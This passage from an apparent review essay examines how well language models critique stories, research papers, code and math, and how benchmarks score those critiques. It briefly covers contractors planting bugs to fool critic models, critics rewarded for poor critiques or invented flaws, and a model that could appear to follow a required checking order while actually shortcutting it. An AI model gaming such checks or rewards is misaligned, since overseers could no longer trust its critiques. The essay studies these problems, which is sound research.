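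Nvidia's AceMath-7B, one of the score-only models, was trained to score solutions to mathematics problems. It was right on 53.5% of the Chinese pairs, while the other three, which were trained on general preferences, were right on between 51.2% and 55.6%. So training on mathematics didn't prepare a model to judge writing, but training on general preferences did no better.

The paper also reports that accuracy ranges from 18.2% to 81.8% across genres. Both extremes come from Chinese poetry, which seems to have had only 11 pairs, judging by the percentages. If so, one model was right on two pairs and the other on nine, and 11 pairs are too few to show much about how well either model judges poetry.

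The best judge here writes out its reasoning, which appears to contradict LitBench, but the three reasoning judges' scores differ too much to show that the reasoning itself helps. Two of them, both with 7 billion parameters, had English scores of 81.8% and 56.8%. The subjects a model has learned to reason about may matter more than whether it writes out its reasoning.

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic on writing alone. For each pair of pieces, the critic states principles that suit the task, writes a critique based on them and scores both pieces from 0 to 10. It earns a reward when the piece that people preferred gets the higher score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the initial examples for the critic to imitate, but it gave the first piece in a pair the higher score about 60% of the time. The researchers therefore showed Claude 1,000 pairs in both orders and kept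 only those where its scores matched the human preference both times. About 500 pairs met that test, compared with the 250 or so expected from random picks, even though the pairs came from a set with clear differences in quality.

If reasoning about fiction helps once a model has practised on fiction, that fits the domain-specific view. But the reward in *Writing-Zero* depends on the critic's scores and their format, so the critic could be rewarded for a poor critique, as the early verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 could.

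### Judges that misunderstand "more creative"

Even when a model can recognise a good story, it may not understand a question about it. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of open models with about 7 billion parameters, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Post-training makes a model's own stories more predictable, and the researchers suspected it would also make the model prefer predictable stories as a judge. When they asked the models which story was better, they estimated that this preference grew by less than one percentage point, though the data don't rule out growth of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most.

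They found a more basic problem when they tested whether the judges could tell a story from a copy with its words shuffled. Each judge saw 60 such pairs in both orders, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B". The table shows how often each judge preferred the real story.

| Stage of training | OLMo-2, "more creative" | OLMo-2, "better" | Zephyr, "more creative" | Zephyr, "better" |
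|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 95% | 100% | 88% | 97% |
| After imitating example answers | 47% | 97% | 13% | 88% |
| After learning from preferences | 47% | 98% | 40% | 98% |
| After a final stage (OLMo-2 only) | 48% | 98% | | |

When asked which text was more creative, most of the trained judges defaulted to answering "A", which averages out to about 50% over the two orders. After its first stage of training, however, Zephyr chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it treated "creative" as equivalent to "unusual".

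These judges could still recognise a story, since they passed when the question used the word "better". They lacked a usable idea of creativity, which requires a piece to be good as well as original. This fits the view that a critic needs to know what readers value. But the models were small and already old in 2026, and larger ones may well pass. Even these judges varied their answers when both texts were real stories, so they didn't always choose "A". The study also has no test on mathematics or code, where an unclear criterion might cause similar trouble.

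### Reviews of research papers

Peer review is a better test of written critique than choosing between stories, because reviewers have to explain what is wrong with a paper. In *Beyond Human-Likeness*, Yang, Thelwall and He (2026) compared 46,748 human reviews of 11,560 papers with one review of each paper by Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google. The papers had been submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They also used Gemma to sort the weaknesses and questions in all the reviews by type.

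A weakness counted as high-order if it concerned the paper's contribution, framing or wider significance, or the authors' awareness of its limits. These made up 45.1% of the weaknesses in human reviews and 37.9% in Gemma's. Gemma's reviews included more about procedures and more often explained why an observation counted as a weakness. Its questions tended to be requests to explain a mechanism or connect parts of the study, while human reviewers' questions more often pointed towards a specific improvement.

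Gemma's reviews listed more than 13 weaknesses each and human reviews about 7, a difference the percentages don't reflect. By a rough calculation, Gemma raised about five high-order weaknesses per review and a human reviewer about three. Gemma therefore didn't overlook such weaknesses, though they made up a smaller share of its total. The study doesn't establish how many of Gemma's points were correct.

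Yang and colleagues also prompted Gemma to focus on what experts look for, such as whether the problem matters and whether the evidence supports the claims. They tested this prompt on 600 papers.

| Measure | People | Gemma, ordinary prompt | Gemma, expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weaknesses that are high-order | 44.6% | 37.7% | 40.6% |
| How fully weaknesses are argued (1 to 5) | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
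| Share of questions that guide revision | 43.7% | 36.4% | 30.7% |

The prompt changed how Gemma argued much more than what it chose to criticise. It made the reviews look more expert, but less useful to an author deciding what to change. One would expect this if choosing the right criticism takes knowledge that an instruction can't supply.

The measurements are rough, because human checkers agreed with Gemma's label for high-order weaknesses 78% of the time. Qwen3-32B's labels agreed better with people's and mostly showed the main differences in the same direction. Both models are fairly small by current standards, so frontier models could have a different profile.

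Some model critiques would fit almost any paper. In *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*, Li, Qin and Sheng (2025) had Google's Gemini Pro write 15 critiques of each of 246 articles from leading journals in information systems, the study of how people and organisations use computing. The most common criticisms were a lack of empirical evidence, findings that might not generalise, and too narrow an analysis. Students, nearly all at graduate level, gave the critiques an average of 3.08 out of 5 for insight.

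However, Gemini had a serious handicap because it saw only each article's introduction and conclusion. It may have complained about missing evidence because the evidence was in the part it didn't see. The 25 most common groups of subjects also account for only about a quarter of the critiques, so most critiques weren't stock complaints, at least judging by their headings.

A lack of specialist knowledge should matter most when judging novelty, because a reviewer has to know what others in the field have already done. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liang and colleagues in which GPT-4 commented on novelty 10.69 times less often than people did, and on the implications of research 7.27 times more often. Shin and colleagues found in 2025 that model reviews concentrated on technical validity and neglected novelty. This pattern supports the domain-specific view, though a model that comments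 less on novelty may still be able to judge it when asked.

### Papers with known errors

None of these reviews came with a list of the paper's actual errors, so a separate group of benchmarks uses papers with at least one known error. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an early test by Liu and Shah, who put one error into each of 13 computer science papers. Models found 7 of the 13 errors. They did poorly when asked for a general review and better when told to look for errors, so a model that misses a flaw in a general review may still be able to find it.

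Authors sometimes withdraw a paper and say why, which provides test cases with errors that nobody planted. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) began with 6,018 papers withdrawn from a preprint server over critical errors. Many of the withdrawal notes mentioned only "some mistakes", and a first filter left 2,190 cases. The researchers then removed papers whose errors a reader couldn't detect from the text, such as a bug in the code or unreliable raw data. Many withdrawn papers never went through peer review and may contain other errors, which a critic gets no credit for finding.

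Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, had language models plant errors in peer-reviewed papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference so that an important claim in each no longer held. After they filtered out trivial changes, 713 altered papers remained, some of them different versions of the same original. The critics had to rank the passages most likely to contain the error.

| Critic | Error in top 3 passages | Error in top 10 passages |
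|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

These models are about a year old, and their successors would probably do better. Still, GPT 5 missed most of the errors even with ten guesses, and a reader checking all ten passages would mostly read text without the planted error.

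The critics probably did not fail for lack of specialist knowledge. The papers were about machine learning, which these models know well, and the planted errors affected whether a claim was sound, not whether it was interesting. The length and density of the papers are a more likely cause, and code review across a large project poses a similar problem. Low scores on expert text can therefore reflect a difficulty that critics face in several domains.

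How often models invent flaws also seems to depend more on the model than on the subject. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) tested three open models on full articles from eight journals, in subjects ranging from chemistry to the humanities. Gemma 3 27B reported "clear errors" in almost all of the articles, and GPT-OSS 120B did so in over 90% of those from six journals. Some of those errors may be real, but the reporting rate depended much more on the model than on the journal. The humanities journal had the fewest reports overall, yet DeepSeek R1 70B still reported clear errors in 58% of the articles for which it gave a usable answer. If a model reports too many errors in every subject, a single correction might help in all of them.

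### Notes on mistakes from another subject

Wu, He and colleagues (*CRITICL*, 2026) directly tested whether critiques from one subject help in another. They collected wrong answers from small models and had GPT-4o-mini label the mistakes and write a critique of each answer. They then gave a larger model up to five of these critiques before it answered a new question. One set of critiques covered mathematics and another covered GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

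| Examples the model saw | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 56.3 | 68.6 |
| Notes from the other subject | 58.4 | 72.6 |
| Notes from both subjects | 59.5 | 74.1 |
| Notes from the same subject | 59.7 | 74.4 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers. The first row comes from separate tests in the same paper, apparently with the same models. Notes from the same subject worked best, but notes from the other subject still produced about 62% of that gain in mathematics and 69% in science. Wu and colleagues suggest that some mistakes, such as skipping a step or overlooking a condition, occur in both subjects, while others, such as misapplying a formula, are specific to one.

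Part of that benefit may come from seeing any critique at all. In a separate test on the same mathematics questions, generic critiques that didn't target a likely mistake raised the score to about 57.3, roughly half the gain from the science notes. With notes on mathematics mistakes made by a different family of models, the score was about 58.1, slightly lower than with the science notes. Which models made the mistakes may therefore matter as much as the subject.

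The differences in mathematics are small, and one of the two tests behind them has a margin of error of almost 5 points either way, so the exact shares are unreliable. The experiment also measures whether critiques help a model answer questions, not whether the model can write them. Both subjects have answer keys, so notes on skipped steps could help a model with chemistry but not with reading a novel.

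### Preferences and written critiques

People who think critique is a general skill can reply that much of the evidence from fiction is about taste. Readers disagree about stories, so even an excellent judge would often fail to match their votes. Disagreement probably doesn't explain everything, though. Fein and colleagues cite research from 1982 in which expert writers agreed closely when they ranked poetry and prose. The small judges in the post-training study also did poorly on a question that depends less on taste. Given one story written for the prompt and one written for a different prompt, they chose the matching story as "better" only 50% to 70% of the time. They might have done better if asked which story fitted the prompt.

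LitBench, WritingPreferenceBench and the post-training study also score only which text a judge prefers, not how well it critiques, and the most accurate judges on LitBench write nothing an author could use. A critic could explain why the middle of a story drags and still be marked wrong for preferring it to one that got more votes. The critic in *Writing-Zero* writes critiques, but its training rewards it for the scores it gives at the end.

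The results on critique itself therefore come from studies of how models critique academic papers. Yang and colleagues classified what the critiques were about, Li and colleagues had readers rate their insight, and Xi and colleagues tested whether a critic could locate a flaw, but not whether it could explain one. The first two studies give the domain-specific view some support. In the first, the critics put less weight on a paper's significance, and in the second, readers found the critiques only moderately insightful. But none of the three studies tested the same critics on code or mathematics, so they can't show whether a good critic of programs is also a good reviewer of papers.

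For fiction, researchers could plant flaws that don't depend on taste, such as a detective who acts on a clue she hasn't yet found, and check whether critics name them. The same critics could look for planted bugs in programs of similar length. If training them to find the bugs also helped them find the plot errors, at least that part of critiquing fiction would draw on a general skill, even if judging the quality of an ending did not.

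## Whether benchmark scores measure the quality of a critique

Benchmarks in different domains use different kinds of score, so their results can differ and all be accurate. CriticBench, where GPT-4 did much better on mathematics than on commonsense questions, scores verdicts. CriticEval, where models did better on chat and summaries than on mathematics, relies mostly on comparing written critiques with references. LitBench measures agreement with Reddit votes, and FLAWS measures whether a critic can locate an error. A model can correctly label an answer wrong without identifying why, or explain a story's faults well and still choose the story that got fewer votes.

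Each kind of score also has errors of its own, and some of these favour one domain over another.

### Right verdicts with poor critiques

Luo and colleagues scored only the verdict because they assumed a correct verdict usually follows from a sound analysis. In the RealCritic paper, Tang and colleagues tested that assumption on 100 competition problems from Lin and colleagues' CriticBench. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critiqued solutions to these problems, writing an analysis and a verdict for each. Graduate students in science and engineering then compared each critique with the known solution and judged whether it had a particular flaw, such as missing the real error.

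| Content of the critique | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 55.3% | 14.6% | 69.9% |
| Poor | 26.0% | 4.1% | 30.1% |
| Total | 81.3% | 18.7% | 100% |

Of the critiques, 81.3% had the right verdict, 30.1% were poor, and 26.0% were both. So 32% of the critiques with the right verdict were poor, and 86% of the poor critiques would pass a benchmark that checks only the verdict. These percentages fit a sample of 123 critiques, 100 of them with the right verdict. If that is the sample, the 32% has a margin of error of about 9 points.

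The 86% is less reliable, because "poor" was defined differently for critiques with right and wrong verdicts. A critique with the right verdict was poor if it missed the true error in a wrong solution or objected to a step in a correct one. A critique with the wrong verdict was poor only if it contradicted its own verdict, so one that approved a wrong solution and found no fault with any step counted as good. If every critique with a wrong verdict counts as poor, the share of poor critiques that pass falls to 26.0 ÷ 44.7, or 58%.

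A few of the critiques marked as poor may also have been right. ProcessBench's experts found a wrong step in 18.8% of MATH solutions with correct final answers, so some objections to such solutions are probably valid.

The problem also occurs outside mathematics. *Solver to System* (2026) asks models whether programs that solve differential equations are valid, and has another model judge the reasons they give. An expert checked 20 cases in which a model had correctly called a corrupted program invalid. The expert found an incorrect claim in four of the ten critiques from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the model judge did so in six. The judge could not be blinded to the verdicts, because 89% of the critiques mentioned them.

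The opposite mismatch also occurs. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to predict only whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critic models still found the planted bug about 54% of the time.

Critiques selected because they led to a corrected answer seem to be better than those selected because their verdict was right. Xi and colleagues, who trained the Critique-RL critic, sampled 600 critiques that had led to the correction of a wrong answer. GPT-4o, given the correct solutions, rated 93.3% of them as high quality, compared with 68% of the critiques with right verdicts in the CriticBench audit. The graders and problems differed, so the gap is only suggestive. About 4% of the 600 critiques misjudged the answer, but the revision still corrected it.

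### Judging an answer by solving the problem again

A critic that solves the problem itself and gets 25 cents for each razor can reject an answer of 75 cents before reading any of the reasoning. This is often the easiest way to reach a correct verdict on a question with a short final answer.

Suppose a critic solves a problem correctly with probability p, and when it fails, it makes the same mistake as the answer it is judging with probability c. If it only compares results, it accepts a right answer with probability p and rejects a wrong one with probability 1 − (1 − p)c. When half the answers are right,

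accuracy = ½ × [p + 1 − (1 − p)c]

With c at 0.2, a critic that can solve half the problems gets 70% of its verdicts right, and one that can solve 90% gets 94% right. The second critic scores 24 points higher, although neither examined any of the reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solved 96.7% of the school arithmetic problems in Tang and colleagues' tests, so by the same calculation it would get about 98% of its verdicts right.

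The same reasoning casts doubt on GPT-4's best result in CriticBench. GPT-4 answered 69.0% of the mathematics questions correctly, and of every 100 answers it judged, about 66 were wrong. If it had only compared each result with its own, and its mistakes never matched the ones it was judging, it would have flagged all 66 wrong answers and about 10.5 of the 34 right ones. That would give a precision of 0.86, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 92.6, the same F1 it actually got. If one in five of its mistakes had matched, the F1 would have been about 89.

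The exact agreement is a coincidence, because GPT-4 probably failed most often on the questions that other models also got wrong. But it shows that GPT-4 could have earned its high critique score in mathematics by re-solving the problems, without reading the solutions. Re-solving would also produce a critique score above its answering score, so that gap does not show that critiquing is easier than solving.

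GPT-4 didn't always re-solve the problem and compare results, however. It answered 94.7% of the algorithmic questions correctly, so comparing results every time would have given it an F1 of about 95, but it scored 63.5. Re-solving is also less useful for code, since two correct programs can look nothing alike and a critic that can't run them has to work out whether they behave the same way. This may partly explain why GPT-4o could solve 120 of the CodeJudge-Eval problems but accurately judge other models' programs on only 31 of them.

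The shortcut fails when the critic shares the answer's mistake. If c is 1, accuracy falls to p, and the critic approves exactly the errors it would make itself. *Coding Triangle* (2025) gives an example using test cases, which pair an input with the output a correct program should produce. QwQ-32B judged official test cases with up to 90% accuracy. When models judged test cases they had written themselves, most of their mistakes were accepting wrong ones.

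Some benchmarks try to stop critics from solving the problem themselves before judging the solution. Tang and colleagues told critics to go through the solution step by step, and used another model to look for critiques that solved the problem first. Human reviewers found that 98 of 100 critiques followed the required order. But these checks cover only what the critic wrote, and a reasoning model can solve the problem before it starts its answer, then write the critique in the required order.

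Benchmarks measure critique better when the critic has to locate the error, because getting a different final answer doesn't reveal which step is wrong. ProcessBench requires the critic to identify the first wrong step. *Hard2Verify* (2025) requires a verdict on every step and counts any step that builds on an earlier error as wrong. Scoring every step still leaves some room for luck. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and steps four to ten are wrong because of an error in step four. A critic that knows the final answer is wrong might guess that the error is in step six and mark steps six to ten as wrong. It would judge eight of the ten steps correctly, but would get no credit on ProcessBench.

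In open-ended tasks such as summarizing an article, a model can't find errors by comparing a response with its own, because two good summaries may have hardly a sentence in common. The model has to read the summary and check it against the article. As models get better at solving mathematics problems, their verdicts on mathematics will improve because they'll have more accurate answers to compare solutions with. This won't improve their critiques of summaries, so a growing gap between mathematics and summaries wouldn't show that models had become better at examining mathematical arguments.

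Re-solving the problem is a good way to check whether an answer is right. It is much less useful for finding which line to fix, and it is no use on problems the critic can't solve.

### Grading against a reference

Reference critiques let a benchmark score the written critique as well as the verdict, but only if the grader can use them. Lan and colleagues tested four models as graders in CriticEval by comparing the models' scores for critiques with human scores. The table gives the correlations, multiplied by 100.

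| Grader | With a reference critique | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 66.18 | 47.26 |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 38.97 | 22.35 |
| Claude-instant-1 | 36.88 | 19.88 |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.28 | 16.38 |

The average for people was 79.03. The references raised the correlations of the first three models by 17 to 19 points but barely raised GPT-3.5's, so a good reference can't compensate for a weak grader. GPT-4 came closer to people when it graded revised answers (82.10 against 87.04 for people) and critiques that compared two answers (70.27 against 76.55).

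In one case, a reference critique helped GPT-4 grade another critique. A user wanted a recipe for koldskål, a cold Danish dessert made with buttermilk, and a model replied with an endless list of ingredients that began with chopped onion, carrot and celery. GPT-4 critiqued the reply and found nothing wrong. When GPT-4 then graded that critique without a reference, it gave a very high score. It lowered the score after seeing a reference critique that explained what koldskål is.

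References seem to help more in deciding whether something is right than in deciding how much a flaw matters. In *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro judged written plans for solving programming problems by comparing each with a known good plan. It agreed with an expert on whether the plan was correct in 18 of 22 cases, but agreed less consistently on how severe the flaws were.

### How far human agreement limits a score

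When people's scores are the standard, a critic loses points wherever those people disagree. Suppose each person's score is the true quality of an answer plus some random error, and two people's scores have a correlation of r. A perfect judge would then have a correlation of only √r with either of them. If the standard is the average of n people, the highest possible correlation is

√(nr ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r))

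Lan and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.79 between annotators. The highest correlation a grader could reach is then 0.89 with one annotator and 0.96 with the average of three. The human figure of 79.03 is therefore a useful comparison, but a very good grader could beat it. GPT-4's 66.18 was well below both limits, so disagreement between people can't explain most of its errors.

The limit matters more for tasks on which people agree less. If r is 0.3, a perfect judge would score only 0.55 against one person and 0.75 against the average of three. Lan and colleagues give a single agreement figure for all nine tasks, so readers can't use it to adjust the chat and mathematics scores separately.

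The formula also assumes that annotators make independent errors. CriticEval's annotators revised drafts by GPT-4, and people who start from the same draft may agree because they all accepted the same mistake. When that happens, high agreement makes the scores look more reliable than they are, and a critic that spots the mistake loses points.

### Splitting a critique into claims

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, replaced one large judgement of a critique with many small ones. In their method, MetaCritique, GPT-4 writes a reference answer and a reference critique. It then splits both the reference critique and the critique being tested into single claims, and makes a yes-or-no decision about each:

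- Precision = true claims in the critique ÷ all claims in the critique
- Recall = reference claims that the critique covers ÷ all claims in the reference

The answer about escargot only explained how to keep snails in the fridge. A critique might claim that the answer covers only storage, that it leaves out the cooking, and that snails must never go in a fridge. The first two claims are true and the third is invented. If the reference contains six claims and the critique covers two of them, the critique's precision is 0.67, its recall is 0.33 and its F1 is 0.44.

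This avoids a problem with the two measures of precision used in *PaperCritic* and *EnGRICH*. A correct point counts in the critic's favour even if the reference doesn't mention it, and an invented flaw lowers the score whatever it is about.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 300 critiques of answers to reasoning problems, factual questions, summarising tasks and questions about whether one statement follows from another. They left out tasks such as writing code, where a critic needs tools to find the errors. GPT-4 judged single claims correctly 85% to 89% of the time, about as often as a student who did the same work. The resulting F1 scores had a rank correlation with the human standard of 0.84 for critiques written by people and 0.90 for those written by models. When GPT-4 instead gave each critique a mark from 1 to 7, the correlations were only 0.50 and 0.38.

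The comparison makes MetaCritique look better than it should, though, because the human standard is also an F1, calculated from the same claims and references, with people instead of GPT-4 making the yes-or-no decisions. The high correlations therefore show that GPT-4 labels claims much as people do, but not that the F1 measures how good a critique is. Critiques with higher MetaCritique scores also led to better revisions, according to both GPT-4 and human judges, which is a better sign that the score reflects quality.

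The F1 also favours critics that make many claims. Critiques by people contained 3.3 claims on average, and the references contained 7.0. People had the highest precision in the comparison, at 83.19, but their recall was 60.65 and their F1 was 64.02. Auto-J, a model trained as a critic, had a lower precision of 76.43 but a higher F1 of 71.14 because it covered more of the reference. Every claim has the same weight, so a person who names the one fatal error can score lower than a model that lists several minor ones.

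Recall is hardest to justify for creative work. A story can have many good critiques that make different suggestions, and Sun and colleagues accept that no reference could include them all. They therefore say that recall isn't suitable for such tasks, which leaves only precision. A critic can maximise precision by making one safe remark.

MetaCritique also doesn't measure whether a critique helps anyone fix the answer. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) says a good critique should be constructive in this way, as well as accurate and complete. To find out how much each property matters, the researchers took human-written critiques of video captions and had language models damage one property at a time. The same method could test graders. If a grader gives a critique the same mark after its advice on how to fix the problem is removed, the grader isn't measuring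 whether the critique is constructive.

Narrow questions have helped with grading mathematics too. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) first had one model judge a solution's final answer and reasoning together. On 80 examples, its verdicts agreed poorly with people's. A separate judge for the final answer agreed with people almost perfectly, and four more, each checking for one kind of faulty reasoning, also did well. These specialised judges had an overall F1 of 0.93.

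### Planted bugs and natural ones

A grader who knows which flaw was planted only has to check whether the critique found it. CriticGPT's contractors were supposed to plant bugs that a model critic sometimes missed. McAleese and colleagues didn't strictly enforce this rule but found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They updated the critic twice during the project, so the contractors were trying to fool increasingly good models.

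The same contractors then ranked four critiques of each program, three written by models and one their own description of the bug. They tended to rate their own too highly, although they sometimes found a model's critique more helpful.

Without a planted bug, raters have to decide whether an obscure complaint is true and whether the critique has missed something important. They may also be swayed by the critique's style. When McAleese and colleagues used ordinary code with low ratings, raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. They agreed more when the code had a planted bug and they could read its description. They agreed most on whether a critique mentioned the bug, and less on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks.

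This agreement helped in training. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse at finding both planted and natural bugs, at least in automatic tests graded by GPT-4. But raters can agree on a narrow question and still miss part of a critique's value. If a critique overlooks the planted bug but finds a worse one that was already in the code, it gets no credit for that on this question.

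For comparison with planted bugs, McAleese and colleagues collected natural bugs from programs that a rater had scored poorly because of a clear problem. The natural bugs were easier to spot, partly because someone had already noticed each one. The set excludes natural bugs that nobody noticed, which may be harder to spot than the planted ones.

A small experiment supports this. It used competition problems so hard that ChatGPT needed many attempts to produce a program that passed the tests. McAleese and colleagues paired passing programs with failing ones and gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the one that passed. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic didn't significantly improve the contractors' choices.

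Training on planted bugs can also narrow what a critic looks for. McAleese and colleagues found that one version of CriticGPT had learned not to mention many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Its advantage over ChatGPT was larger on planted bugs than on natural ones.

The flaws that matter to users may differ from those that benchmarks test. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained critics to score the work of coding agents. One critic was trained only on benchmark tasks, where tests decide whether the agent succeeded. The researchers then evaluated it on real projects, using two measures of success: whether programmers accepted the proposed change, and how much of the agent's code survived in the final version. The critic's AUC, the chance that it scores a successful piece of work above an unsuccessful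 one, was 0.48 for acceptance and 0.45 for survival, where guessing gives 0.5. Critics also trained on data from real projects reached up to 0.69.

Poor training may explain part of this, because the benchmark-trained critic also did badly on benchmark tasks. When it chose the best of eight attempts, it picked a successful one 45.6% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. These critics also gave scores rather than written critiques. Still, the findings are a reason to doubt that a critic that predicts test results well will also predict what programmers want to keep.

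### Finding more flaws and inventing more

Longer critiques catch more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. A benchmark that measures only recall therefore rewards a critic for flagging everything as a bug.

They built a search procedure to control this. CriticGPT has to quote part of a program and comment on it, and the procedure makes it try several quotations, keeps the most promising and continues from there. It compares 28 critiques in all and chooses the one with the highest value of

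reward model's score + (length bonus × number of quoted passages)

Suppose one critique quotes two passages and scores 2.0, and another quotes five and scores 1.4. With a length bonus of 0.1 per quoted passage, the totals are 2.2 and 1.9, so the shorter critique wins. Raising the bonus to 0.3 makes the totals 2.6 and 2.9, so the longer one wins. A developer can adjust the bonus to favor shorter or longer critiques without retraining the critic.

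McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance between catching real bugs and reporting invented ones is best for producing training data. Contractors working with CriticGPT partly avoided this trade-off, catching about as many bugs as the model did alone but reporting fewer invented ones. A single score for a critic therefore doesn't show which balance its developer chose, though the developer could have chosen another.

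Repeated checking involves the same choice. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system that accepts a proof only if it passes five separate checks. The researchers say the verifier seldom misses a critical error but sometimes reports gaps that no mathematician would count, though they didn't measure how often. Suppose each independent check has a 10% chance of missing a real error and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm. A flawed proof would pass all five only once in 100,000 attempts, but a correct proof would pass only 59% of the time. The system therefore includes a review step that deletes mistaken complaints.

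It can be hard to say whether a critic has invented a flaw in a piece of prose. *The Memory Trap* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on a business argument that rejected a choice between keeping old customers and finding new ones. Normally the model praised this as a wise refusal of a false choice, and it never called it a flaw in ten trials. When the researchers gave it saved notes from an earlier conversation in which a student had asked for strict grading, it asserted a flaw in all ten trials. In the published example, it called the same passage a straw man, on the grounds that nobody had proposed the choice.

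Either reading of that passage is defensible, whereas running a program can often settle whether a reported bug is real. But the model's judgment of the argument changed because of its instructions, not because of anything in the text. A benchmark for essays could test for this by giving critics the same sound essay under both friendly and harsh instructions. If the serious flaws they report depend mostly on the instructions, a high score for finding flaws is weak evidence of good critique.

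### Planting flaws in essays and advice

Many flaws in prose are definite enough to insert deliberately. An editor could make an essay contradict itself, remove the evidence for its main claim, or add a step to a car-cleaning guide that tells readers to remove the fuel tank. A dull ending or a lack of originality would be much harder to insert, because graders might not agree that the new version was worse.

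Saunders and colleagues did this with misleading summaries, but most later examples use research papers. *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), the early test in which models found 7 of 13 planted errors, used very short papers written for the experiment, with little more than a setting and some claims. Xi and colleagues suggest updating FLAWS with newer models to see whether the benchmark gets harder as models get better at planting errors, or easier as they get better at finding them.

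The test closest to critiquing an ordinary essay may be *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which uses ten psychology papers. The researchers made errors in the papers from a list of 62 types, including faulty statistics, measures that don't capture what they should and conclusions that go beyond the evidence. The first 100 errors were so basic that the models found them immediately. To make subtler ones, the researchers had to delete text as well as change it.

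Deletion would suit essays and advice, where the worst flaw is often something missing. For example, a guide to moving abroad could read just as smoothly without its warning about a visa deadline. But the psychology benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, so a critic could score well by complaining that every study lacks something. Giving critics the original papers too, and counting how often they made the same complaint, would help correct for this.

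Planted flaws in prose can also be too easy to spot. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a language model to add contradictions to research papers, and human raters thought some of the contradictions interrupted the flow of the text. All the review systems in the study did worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. CriticGPT's planted bugs, by contrast, were harder to catch than the natural ones, but contractors had planted them to try to fool a critic, and people had already caught the natural ones. Whether planted flaws are too hard or too easy therefore depends on how researchers make them and what they compare them with.

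No benchmark that plants flaws in everyday advice seems to be widely used, but *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tests advice differently. A system with known rules rejects a request, and a model explains the decision. For example, a landlord's system might reject an applicant for having a low income and no references, while the model's explanation mentions only the income. That reason is true, but an applicant who only gets a better-paid job will be rejected again. Because the rules are known, the researchers can calculate whether acting on an explanation would get the request approved.

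They then asked three models to judge 2,800 explanations. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings separated useful explanations from useless ones only slightly better than chance. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna rated a useful explanation above a useless one 97% of the time, Gemma-4-31B 92% of the time, and Qwen3.8-27B only 67% of the time. The researchers could tell which judges to trust because they could calculate the right answer. Someone choosing a judge for essays would have to rely on human readers, who may disagree.

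## Whether critiques lead to better answers

In 2023 several researchers reported that a language model could improve its answers by critiquing and rewriting them. One method, Self-Refine, had a single model alternate between the two without extra training. Later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by Huang, Chen and colleagues, cast doubt on this for reasoning problems. Xie and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that repeated self-correction can make answers worse unless the model gets outside feedback. Such feedback includes test results or being told that an answer is wrong.

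*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a paradox that may explain the result. If a model can identify where it went wrong, it is unclear why it didn't give the right answer to begin with.

Models can sometimes correct a wrong answer by critiquing it. One problem in RealCritic is to find how many lawns three people can mow together in two hours, if two of them need 48 minutes per lawn and the third needs 24. A model first answered nine because it rounded 2.5 lawns down to two for each of the slower people. In its self-critique, it wrote that unfinished lawns count when people work together, and it corrected the answer to ten.

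### When revision raises accuracy

Revision fixes some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. Xie and colleagues, who trained the CTRL critic, describe this with two probabilities. Let a be the chance that a right answer stays right, and b the chance that a wrong answer gets fixed. If a share p of the answers is right before revision, then afterwards

new accuracy = pa + (1 − p)b

The first term counts the right answers that survive, and the second counts the wrong answers that revision fixes. Accuracy stops changing when the new value equals the old one. Setting p = pa + (1 − p)b and solving for p gives

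limit = b ÷ (1 − a + b)

In Xie and colleagues' example of strong critique, 90% of right answers stay right after a round of revision (a = 0.9) and 30% of wrong answers are fixed (b = 0.3), which gives an accuracy limit of 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 75%. Their example of weak critique, with a = 0.7 and b = 0.15, gives a limit of 33%. With strong critique, a model that starts with 10% of its answers right reaches 36% after one round, 52% after two and 61% after three. But revision lowers the accuracy of any model that is already above its limit. With the same strong critique, a model that starts at 90% drops to 84% after one round, because most of its answers are already right and revision spoils more of them than it fixes.

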